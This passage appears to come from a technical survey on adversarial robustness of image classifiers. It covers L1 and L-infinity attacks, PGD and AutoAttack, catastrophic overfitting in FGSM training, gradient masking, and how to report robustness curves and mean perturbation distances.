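| Elastic-net | κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
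| Elastic-net | κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net | κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

For targeted attacks, the best elastic-net setting succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average L1 distance of 93.5. PGD's best rate was 68.5%, with an average L1 distance of 188.3.

PGD's larger L1 distances are expected, because PGD is not designed to keep L1 small. Its untargeted success rate also means little, since a budget of 0.8 is enough to erase any digit. The elastic-net results are more interesting because an L1 distance of 57.7, equivalent to switching about 58 of the 784 pixels fully on or off, was enough to fool the defended network almost every time.

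Sharma and Chen concluded that L-infinity distance alone is a poor measure of visual distortion. They supported this with example images in which the elastic-net digits look much cleaner than PGD digits with a similar L-infinity distance. However, the perturbations that fooled the network most reliably were still large, with an average L2 distance of 5.84 at κ = 50. Many MNIST digits can already be halfway to another class at an L2 distance of 4.5, so some of the altered digits may have been ambiguous to people too.

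They also tried to extend the defence by training it against larger L-infinity budgets. With a budget of 0.3, the network kept 91.14% accuracy under the attack it trained on. At 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits, about what a model would get by giving every image the same label.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, responded to this kind of attack by arguing that an attack paper must keep to the threat model that the defence states. If a defence claims robustness to L2 perturbations up to 1.5, a successful L-infinity attack outside that limit does not break the claim. Such an attack is still useful research because it shows that the defence may have limited value in practice. They cite Sharma and Chen as an example of work that explicitly goes outside the original threat model.

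The average elastic-net perturbation changed at least one pixel by 0.8 or more, while the published claim for the defence covers only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The attack therefore does not contradict the published L-infinity result, but it is good evidence against using this network where an attacker could make large changes to a few pixels.

Tramèr and Boneh give a theoretical reason why a defence can be strong against L1 attacks and weak against L-infinity attacks, or the reverse. They consider a two-class problem in which the correct label y is +1 or −1. One strong input feature usually equals y. Many weak features each have an average of ηy for some small η, but together they also reveal the label. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η cannot do that, but can reverse the average of every weak feature at once.

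A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attacker but fails against the L1 attacker, while one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this problem can have an average error below one half across the two attacks, so none can do better than always giving the same label. The trade-off was smaller in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where training against several kinds of perturbation usually raised the error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against one.

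### Limiting the change to each value

In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues asked how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to individual values. They kept the L1 budget fixed and added a cap c on the change to any one value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, with every pixel between 0 and 1

They applied the cap to APGD, SLIDE and a minimum-norm attack called FMN, and enforced it during the search by projecting onto all the limits together. They ran the three attacks on six ordinary networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, for 18 combinations of attack and network. The main budgets were 4 on the CIFAR datasets (a third of the usual 12 for CIFAR-10) and 20 on ImageNet.

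For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate, counting only images classified correctly before the attack. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 combinations. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the median peak change fell by 80%. The table shows five of the combinations.

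| Network | Attack | Cap, in levels | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD | 16 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SLIDE | 32 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | APGD | 2 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD | 4 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD | 4 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% |

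The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which guarantees at least 95%, so the size of the caps is more informative. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16 levels, an attack can use its whole budget on as few as 64 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The cap still allows a sparse perturbation, but rules out one made of a few very bright or dark dots. A stricter rule, requiring 99% of the original success, raises the median cap from 8 to 32 levels.

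Clipping the perturbation after the attack has finished works much less well than searching under the cap. On CIFAR-10 with a 16-level cap, clipping APGD's finished perturbations gave a success rate of 46.7%, against 92.2% when APGD searched under the cap. For FMN, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack use that budget elsewhere. FMN's success rate probably falls further because FMN looks for perturbations that only just cause an error, so removing almost any part of one restores the correct label.

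The comparison also depends on how strong the uncapped attacks were. Every capped perturbation is allowed without the cap, so a perfect uncapped attack could never do worse than a capped one. Yet on the ImageNet ViT-B/16 network, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32 levels. The selected 4-level cap kept only 85% of that higher success rate, so it would have failed the 95% rule with that rate as the baseline. On ResNet-50, repeating the search five times halved a gap of the same kind from 4 points to 2, which suggests that limited computation explains at least part of such gaps. On CIFAR-10, APGD's uncapped success rate was within 2.3 points of the full L1-AutoAttack's, so the baseline was reasonably strong there.

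Results were more mixed for adversarially trained networks. The table gives the tightest cap, in brightness levels, that kept 95% of each attack's success.

| Network trained against | APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 64 |
| All three norms, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 64 |
| L-infinity attacks, CIFAR-10 | none of the caps | 64 |
| L-infinity attacks, ImageNet | none of the caps | 4 |

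APGD needed large changes to individual values against both networks trained for L-infinity robustness, which makes sense because these networks had learned to withstand small changes spread over many values. An attack that caps the change to each value would miss some of their weaknesses, so its result should not be treated as L1 robust accuracy.

SLIDE's 4-level cap on ImageNet is weak evidence against this. Without a cap, SLIDE fooled that network on 6% of the 731 images, or about 44, while APGD fooled it on 21%. Keeping 95% of SLIDE's success therefore meant losing at most two images.

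## Weak and strong attacks at the same budget

The budget limits how much an attack may change an image, but the number of errors caused within that limit depends on how well the attack searches. Kurakin and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 on the 8-bit scale and recorded how often one undefended network misclassified the altered images. The error rate was 65% under FGSM, 78% under a multi-step version of FGSM and 100%, after rounding, under a multi-step attack that targeted the least likely class. An evaluator could therefore report a robust accuracy of 35%, 22% or 0% for the same network at the same budget, depending on the attack.

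### Many small steps

The multi-step version of FGSM is the basic iterative method:

1. Start from the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and inside the valid range.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

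Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and took 20 steps when ε was 16. A pixel can reach the edge of the budget in 16 steps, so the other four allow for some changes of direction.

FGSM measures the slope of the loss once, while the iterative attack measures it again after every step. In the earlier one-pixel example, the full FGSM step overshoots the peak and lowers the loss. Steps of 0.01 reach the peak at δ = 0.04 and stop there.

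Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually adds a random starting point. Small steps climb only the nearest peak of the loss, and if the loss is completely flat at the clean image, an attack that starts there never moves. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, describe PGD for an L-infinity budget in these steps:

1. Draw a random change between −ε and ε for every value and add it to the clean image.
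2. Compute the gradient and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip every change to between −ε and ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for N steps.
5. Restart from new random points, and keep the most damaging result.

In papers, PGD-10 often means ten steps, and PGD-50-10 means 50 steps with ten random starts. PGD-50-10 needs 500 gradients per image, while FGSM needs one. These names leave out the step size, which can matter just as much. Three steps of 2/255 from the clean image can move a pixel by at most 6/255, so they cannot use all of an 8/255 budget.

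Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that an attack uses enough steps by doubling the number and seeing whether it succeeds more often. They say that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite one case that needed a million. They also say that running both the basic iterative method and PGD achieves little, because the two attacks are almost the same.

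### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose step sizes and other settings for each defence. The standard version runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss starts at a random point with a step size of 2ε and takes 100 steps, adding some momentum from the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, it tests whether at least three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss and whether the best loss has improved. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

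**Targeted APGD on a different loss.** The same search runs again with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which uses the model's raw class scores z. In its untargeted form, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. AutoAttack uses a targeted form with a slightly different denominator, and aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

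**Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack. It approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface, moves towards the nearest point on that surface, and steps back towards the original image after each success. The image counts as broken if the smallest perturbation the attack finds is within ε.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, starts with vertical stripes of +ε and −ε, then repeatedly picks a random square and sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. It keeps each change only if the model's scores move towards an error. The squares shrink over up to 5,000 queries.

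The DLR loss is included because the gradient of the cross-entropy can become zero. Suppose the three highest scores are 12, 10 and 7, with 12 for the correct class. The DLR is −(12 − 10)/(12 − 7) = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the predicted label nor the DLR, but the correct class now leads by 200. The probabilities of the other classes are then too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is exactly zero.

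### Stronger attacks can reverse a ranking

A weak attack can misrank defences if a stronger attack lowers their accuracy by different amounts. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, provide evidence that it does. They trained the same ResNet-18 with more than 20 methods, most of them designed to use less compute than PGD training. The table shows robust accuracy for four methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. SSAT and LIET are single-step training methods.

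| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 52.40 | 51.46 | 38.33 |
| PGD | 48.35 | 46.31 | 44.33 |
| LIET | 56.69 | 55.97 | 49.99 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 55.05 | 54.17 | 50.49 |

Under PGD-50, SSAT is 5 points ahead of PGD training, but under AutoAttack it is 6 points behind. LIET also loses its lead over PGD with averaged weights, but the final gap is only half a point.

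Running more steps of one attack is a poor substitute for trying a different attack. SSAT's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when PGD went from 10 steps to 50, which would have been reassuring, but AutoAttack then lowered it by another 13 points.

The benchmark also appears to contain a more extreme case. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 47.19% accuracy over three runs under PGD-50 and 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.27 points. If two of the runs gave similar results, the third run's accuracy must have been about 47% under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack.

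### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, harmful perturbations still exist within the budget, but the gradient does not lead to them. Huge scores, as in the DLR example, are one cause. Rounding pixel values inside the model also makes the gradient zero, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. Random processing can change the gradient each time it is computed. A network can also learn a loss surface so sharply curved that the gradient at the clean image points in a useless direction.

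Gradient masking does not stop an attacker who finds a direction another way. Carlini and colleagues mention changing the loss function and estimating the gradient by querying the model. An attacker can also use a transferred attack, building perturbations on a substitute model with useful gradients and trying them on the defended one. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible.

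### How one step can reveal the label

In label leaking, which made FGSM images easier to classify than clean ones in the earlier ImageNet example, the gradients may be accurate but the perturbation itself gives away the answer. The effect is easiest to see in a model that separates two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of a weighted sum with weights w. FGSM moves the sum towards the wrong class, so its perturbation is

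δ = −ε · y · sign(w)

Every image in the positive class therefore receives the same pattern, and every image in the negative class receives its exact opposite. A second model that can detect the pattern can determine the correct label from it alone. Deep networks produce more varied gradients, but Kurakin and colleagues think their networks learned to recognise something similar.

A label counts as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but incorrectly when it does not. By this definition, the adversarially trained MNIST network from the 2014 FGSM paper had 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak corrected.

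The leak was much larger in the ImageNet example, but it disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

### The early FGSM-trained networks

The first sign of a problem with FGSM training was a small gap in accuracy that Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014. Their FGSM-trained MNIST network had 82.1% accuracy on FGSM images made with its own gradients and 80.4% on FGSM images made with an undefended network. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who works from a different model, so the lower accuracy on transferred images suggests that the network's own gradients had become slightly less useful for attacking it.

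Kurakin and colleagues found a much larger failure in 2016. They trained an ImageNet network on images from a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which avoids label leaking. The table shows accuracy under that attack and under its multi-step version. Clean accuracy was between 77% and 79% in every case.

| Network and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
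| Trained network, many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Undefended network, many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At ε = 16, the trained network seemed to lose almost no accuracy under the one-step attack, but it got nearly every image wrong under the multi-step one. Under the basic iterative method, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly worse than the undefended network's 25.9%. Training on multi-step attacks did not help either, and the researchers suggested that it might require much larger models.

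In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels. Their wide network trained on FGSM images had 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The same network trained with PGD had 87.3%, 56.1% and 45.8%. A comparison using only FGSM would have put the FGSM-trained network 39 points ahead, even though it classified no images correctly under PGD. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* attributes the apparent robustness of one-step training mainly to gradient masking, citing work from 2017. One proposed remedy was to train on images made to fool other networks.

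### Catastrophic overfitting

These results are for fully trained networks. Wong and colleagues found that, during FGSM training, a network often becomes moderately robust to PGD at first, then suddenly loses that robustness, often within one pass through the training data. They named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under FGSM stays high or even jumps when it happens, as in the ResNet-18 run described earlier.

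The collapse makes the problem worse because FGSM no longer produces images that fool the network. The network then trains on effectively clean images, which does nothing to restore its robustness.

This can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that one filter can be enough to make the loss highly nonlinear around an image.

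The simplest remedy is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it drops. This recovers a network that was robust earlier, but leaves its training unfinished. *SORA*, a 2026 paper on second-order attacks, groups other remedies by strategy, including adding random noise and adapting the step size.

### Random starts

Wong and colleagues started each FGSM training step from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

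| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 min |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

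Adding a random start brought a useless defence to within 5 points of PGD training, in less than a fifth of the time. However, the result depended on the step size, and clean accuracy did not reveal the failures, because the two networks with zero robustness had almost the same clean accuracy as the successful one with the 8/255 step.

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the budget, whereas plain FGSM produces only changes of exactly +ε, −ε or zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every final change to +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on changes smaller than ε was not essential.

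Their own explanation was that a random start shortens the average perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. With a step of 10/255, the typical change is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM with the shortened step of 7/255 did almost as well as FGSM with a random start, which reached 45.60%. Both used early stopping.

Random starts only shift the collapse to larger budgets. With the recommended step of 1.25ε, they raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. At 16/255, early stopping recovered 22.24% accuracy, well below the 30.65% from PGD training.

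### Gradient alignment and larger noise

GradAlign, the remedy proposed by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty to the training loss for gradients that change direction within the budget:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is the same measure used to track the collapse. The penalty slows training because the computer has to differentiate the gradient itself.

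de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed a cheaper method, N-FGSM, which makes each training image as follows:

1. Add random noise between −2ε and 2ε to every value.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, without clipping the total change back to ε.

With a budget of 8/255, a training image can differ from the original by up to 24 levels per value, but the attacks used for testing must stay within 8 levels.

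N-FGSM's success is a problem for the idea that short perturbations prevent the collapse. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, N-FGSM's root-mean-square change is about 1.5ε, compared with ε for FGSM. Yet it avoided the collapse at budgets where random starts failed. De Jorge and colleagues found that models trained with N-FGSM kept a smooth loss surface, much like those trained with GradAlign, so the noise may work by discouraging sharp curvature.

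The amount of noise has to suit the step size. With noise of up to ε, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 49.68% for a step of 1.25ε and zero for a step of 1.5ε. The default settings also needed adjusting for some larger budgets.

On ImageNet, all three one-step methods performed similarly at small budgets. The figures are accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
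|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with a random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |

De Jorge and colleagues describe N-FGSM as consistently more robust, but plain FGSM was marginally ahead at 2/255. They list random-start FGSM as failing at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, although it scored 46.08% there in another of their experiments. The method probably becomes unreliable near this budget, with small differences in training deciding the outcome.

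Pan and Yao offer a more recent comparison under AutoAttack, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

N-FGSM gets almost the same result as GradAlign in about a third of the time. Plain FGSM may have collapsed during training and still scored 37.28%, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images during training. The scores therefore show what a careful user could get by keeping the best version, but not how often training failed.

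### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack starts to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. A penalty on these images prevented the collapse in its experiments. In tests by Pan and Yao, the related method N-AAER scored 47.38% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, no better than N-FGSM. On CIFAR-100, N-AAER scored 22.74% and N-FGSM 24.86%.

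*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features shared between classes. This loss could just as easily be a result of the collapse as a cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. On this account, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as a trigger, which fits well with its high accuracy under FGSM but not under other attacks.

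Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two saved versions, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. A weak multi-step attack can therefore fail to reveal the collapse, just as completely as FGSM does.

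The decline was less sudden than it looked from one pass to the next. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the direction of the training attack drifted away from that of PGD. The images classified by the smallest margin generally lost robustness first.

Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, and the averaged network stayed at 44–46% throughout. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness, so minimizing that loss did little to reverse the collapse. To fix this, he resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far.

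This reset prevented every collapse in a stronger one-step method that otherwise collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, the method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, practically equal to the benchmark's 50.49% for PGD with averaged weights. The reset did not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan also co-wrote the benchmark that supplied the comparison figures, so an independent test would be useful.

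### What FGSM is good for

FGSM remains useful in training because it needs little computation and can produce real robustness, although only a stronger test can confirm that robustness. Using a random start and standard speed-ups, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in about 6 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for PGD training with the same speed-ups. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, where small networks could be verified exactly, FGSM training gave 96.8% verified accuracy and PGD training gave 96.7%.

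FGSM is a quick first test of a defence. If it makes the network misclassify most images within the budget, the defence has failed, and adding a slower attack can only reveal more errors. FGSM can also expose programming mistakes. If it barely affects an undefended network, the evaluator should check the pixel scale and the code before testing anything else.

FGSM perturbations also transfer well. In the ImageNet experiment at ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues passed the images built on the first network to a second one with the same architecture but different initial weights.

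| Attack | Error rate, first network | Error rate, second network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 51% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% |

The strongest attack on the first network was the weakest on the second. Kurakin and colleagues suggest this may be because iterative attacks are tailored to the details of one network. An attack's strength therefore depends on what the attacker knows, as well as on the budget.

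### Signs that an attack has failed

Several kinds of impossible or implausible results can show that a defence's high robust accuracy comes from a poor attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for these results before trusting any defence.

At the same budget, a multi-step attack should break more images than FGSM, because it can use everything FGSM uses and then correct its direction. If it breaks fewer, the step size may be wrong or the code may contain a mistake. Plotting the loss after each step helps to find the fault, since a working attack should mostly raise the loss.

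True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. The trained ImageNet network's accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 73.5% to 74.5% between ε = 2 and ε = 8, which suggested that the attack was weak even without the multi-step test. A one-step attack may fail at a larger budget simply because it overshoots. An evaluator can allow for this by trying several step lengths and counting an image as broken if any of them works.

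If accuracy stays above zero under a PGD attack with no limit on the perturbation, the attack is faulty, because it should succeed every time. Accuracy should already be no better than guessing at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on the unit scale, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

**Random noise can find errors that a gradient attack misses.** Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. If noise succeeds on an image that survived the gradient attack, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example. The comparison has to be made image by image because averages can hide these misses. If a gradient attack breaks 60 of 100 images and noise breaks only 5, those 5 could all be among the 40 that survived the gradient attack.

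The same reasoning applies when a gradient-free or transferred attack fools the model on images where a white-box gradient attack failed. Both results suggest gradient masking. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is another warning sign, and with a one-step attack it suggests label leaking.

A defence can pass all these checks and still be ineffective, because even a strong standard attack may work badly on a defence unlike those it was designed to break. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to work out why a particular defence might stop existing attacks, and then to design an attack that gets around that obstacle.

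## Reporting robustness across perturbation levels

Robust accuracy at one budget leaves out how a defence performs at every other budget. A robustness curve fills this gap by plotting robust accuracy against ε for one model and one norm. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest valid perturbation that makes the model misclassify test image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model already gets the image wrong. For N test images, the curve is

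ρ(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N

Robust accuracy at ε is the fraction of test images with dᵢ > ε, where dᵢ is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image i. These are exactly the images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. An image with dᵢ = 9/255 counts as correct at a budget of 8/255 and as an error at 9/255 and above.

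The curve starts at clean accuracy, falls by 1/N at the smallest distance that fools the model on each image, and reaches zero at the largest of these distances. A curve drawn with a real attack lies on or above the true curve, because the distances the attack finds are upper bounds on the smallest ones. Scionis and colleagues note that giving an attack more queries (forward or backward passes through the model) can lower its curve but not raise it, provided the evaluator keeps the smallest perturbation found so far.

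### Two ways to draw the curve

An evaluator can run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several budgets and plot the accuracy at each. Twenty budgets take about twenty times as much computation as one, and the accuracy between those budgets remains unknown. Scionis and colleagues drew curves for AutoAttack this way, using ten budgets per model and joining the points with straight lines. If an attack breaks an image at one budget, the evaluator should count that image as broken at all larger budgets, even if the attack fails there.

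Carlini and colleagues suggest a more efficient version that searches for each image's critical budget separately. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) runs the attack ten times per image, starting with a budget of 1/255 for L-infinity attacks. The search doubles the budget after each failure or halves it after each success until it has found one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between them.

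Suppose an image's smallest distance is 9 brightness levels (9/255) and the attack is perfect. The attack fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels and succeeds at 16. The search then tries 12, 10, 9, 8.5 and 8.75, and returns a distance of 9, accurate to within a quarter of a level. This method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at larger ones. FGSM can overshoot and fail at a larger budget, so the search may return a distance that is too large.

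The other way is to run a minimum-norm attack once per image, sort the distances and count how many exceed each budget, which gives the whole curve from one set of runs.

Minimum-norm attacks have a harder problem to solve, because they must cause an error and keep the perturbation small at the same time. Gradient descent cannot use the predicted label directly, since the label changes in jumps. The elastic-net attack and Carlini and Wagner's attacks replace it with a smooth penalty and search for the right weight on that penalty. Other attacks adjust the budget as they go. Scionis and colleagues adapted APGD, AutoAttack's gradient attack, in this way:

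1. Estimate a starting budget from the dual norm of the gradient, using the linear approximation.
2. Take a gradient step and project the result onto the current budget.
3. If the model misclassifies the result, shrink the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, enlarge the budget.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller changes to the budget, and return the smallest successful perturbation.

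They took the rule in step 3 from FMN, the minimum-norm attack that Shirian and colleagues used in their L1 experiments.

Measuring robust accuracy across a whole range of perturbation budgets can take about as many queries as measuring it carefully at one. On 13 models that Scionis and colleagues held out for testing, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries at the standard L-infinity budget, and the most robust models required the most. Their smallest set of minimum-norm attacks used up to 4,000 queries and gave robust accuracy at every budget.

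A curve computed with few queries may be enough to reject a new defence. In one example, the curve of a CIFAR-10 defence after 4,000 queries was already below that of a rival after 12,000 queries at every perturbation size. More queries could only have lowered the new defence's curve, so there was no need to run them. But the rival's curve is also an upper bound, and a different attack might lower it more. The rejection therefore depends on the attacks used being strong against both defences.

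### Why an unlimited attack needs a distance

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every image, so its success rate cannot distinguish a very robust model from an undefended one. The useful result is how far the attack had to move each image. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against distance, with the axis long enough for accuracy to reach zero, and giving the mean or median distance if there is room for only one number. An evaluator can also choose a threshold and count the attack as failed on any image that needed a larger perturbation, which gives a success rate at a stated budget.

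Cinà and colleagues tested one implementation of BB, a minimum-norm attack, on five CIFAR-10 models. Under the L1 norm, it succeeded on only 38% of images, even with no limit on perturbation size. Other L1 attacks reached 100% on the same models, so the failures are weak evidence of the models' robustness.

### Two defences on ten images

Suppose an evaluator tests two defences on the same ten images and finds these smallest L-infinity distances, in brightness levels (units of 1/255):

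- Defence A: 0, 0, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12
- Defence B: 0, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 14, 16, 18, 20

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves.

| Budget in levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defence B | 90% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The curves cross twice. Defence B is ahead at very small budgets because it classifies one more clean image correctly. Defence A is ahead at most budgets between 4 and 10 levels, but its accuracy falls to zero by 12. Which defence appears better depends on which of the usual one-number summaries is used.

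| Summary | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 90% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 70% | 50% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 13/255 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median distance | 9.5 | 8 | A |
| Mean distance | 7.8 | 9.7 | B |

All five rows are correct, and each is relevant to a different question. If the threat model limits the attacker to 8/255, defence A is the better choice, and B's strength at 13/255 is irrelevant. If nobody knows the attacker's limit, the curves are more useful than any single row.

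The median is the distance at which the attack has broken half the images, and it does not depend on how large the distances for the remaining images are. If the four largest distances for defence B were all 100 levels, its median would still be 8, while its mean would rise from 9.7 to 42.9.

### The mean is the area under the curve

A curve for a single image has a height of 1 up to that image's smallest distance and 0 afterwards, so the area under it equals the distance. The curve for N images is the average of these single-image curves, and its area is the average of their distances:

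∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

For defence A, the curve's height is 0.8 for the first 5 levels, 0.7 for the next 4, and then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one level each. The area under it is 4 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 7.8, the same as the mean.

If a curve stops early, the area under it is smaller than the mean distance, because any distance beyond the stopping point is counted as equal to it. The choice of stopping point can therefore change which defence looks better.

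| Area measured up to | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 12 levels | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 13 levels | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 20 levels | 7.8 | 9.7 |

A paper that reports an area therefore has to state where the curve ends. An area also weights every budget in its range equally. Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not show whether a defence is stronger against small or large perturbations, and they advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. In defence B's total, 68 of the 97 levels come from four images, all at distances well above the standard budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found doubtful labels even at 8/255, so part of a large area may come from budgets at which the original label is no longer reliable.

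### How reported mean distances go wrong

If an attack fails on an image, it returns no distance to include in the average. Suppose the attack on defence B fails on the two most robust images, which require perturbations of 18 and 20 levels. The reported result then depends on how the evaluator handles those two images.

| Treatment of the two failures | Mean for B | Median for B |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the attack succeeds on all ten | 9.7 | 8 |
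| Leave them out | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Record the full pixel range, 255 levels | 56.9 | 8 |
| Record an infinite distance | infinite | 8 |

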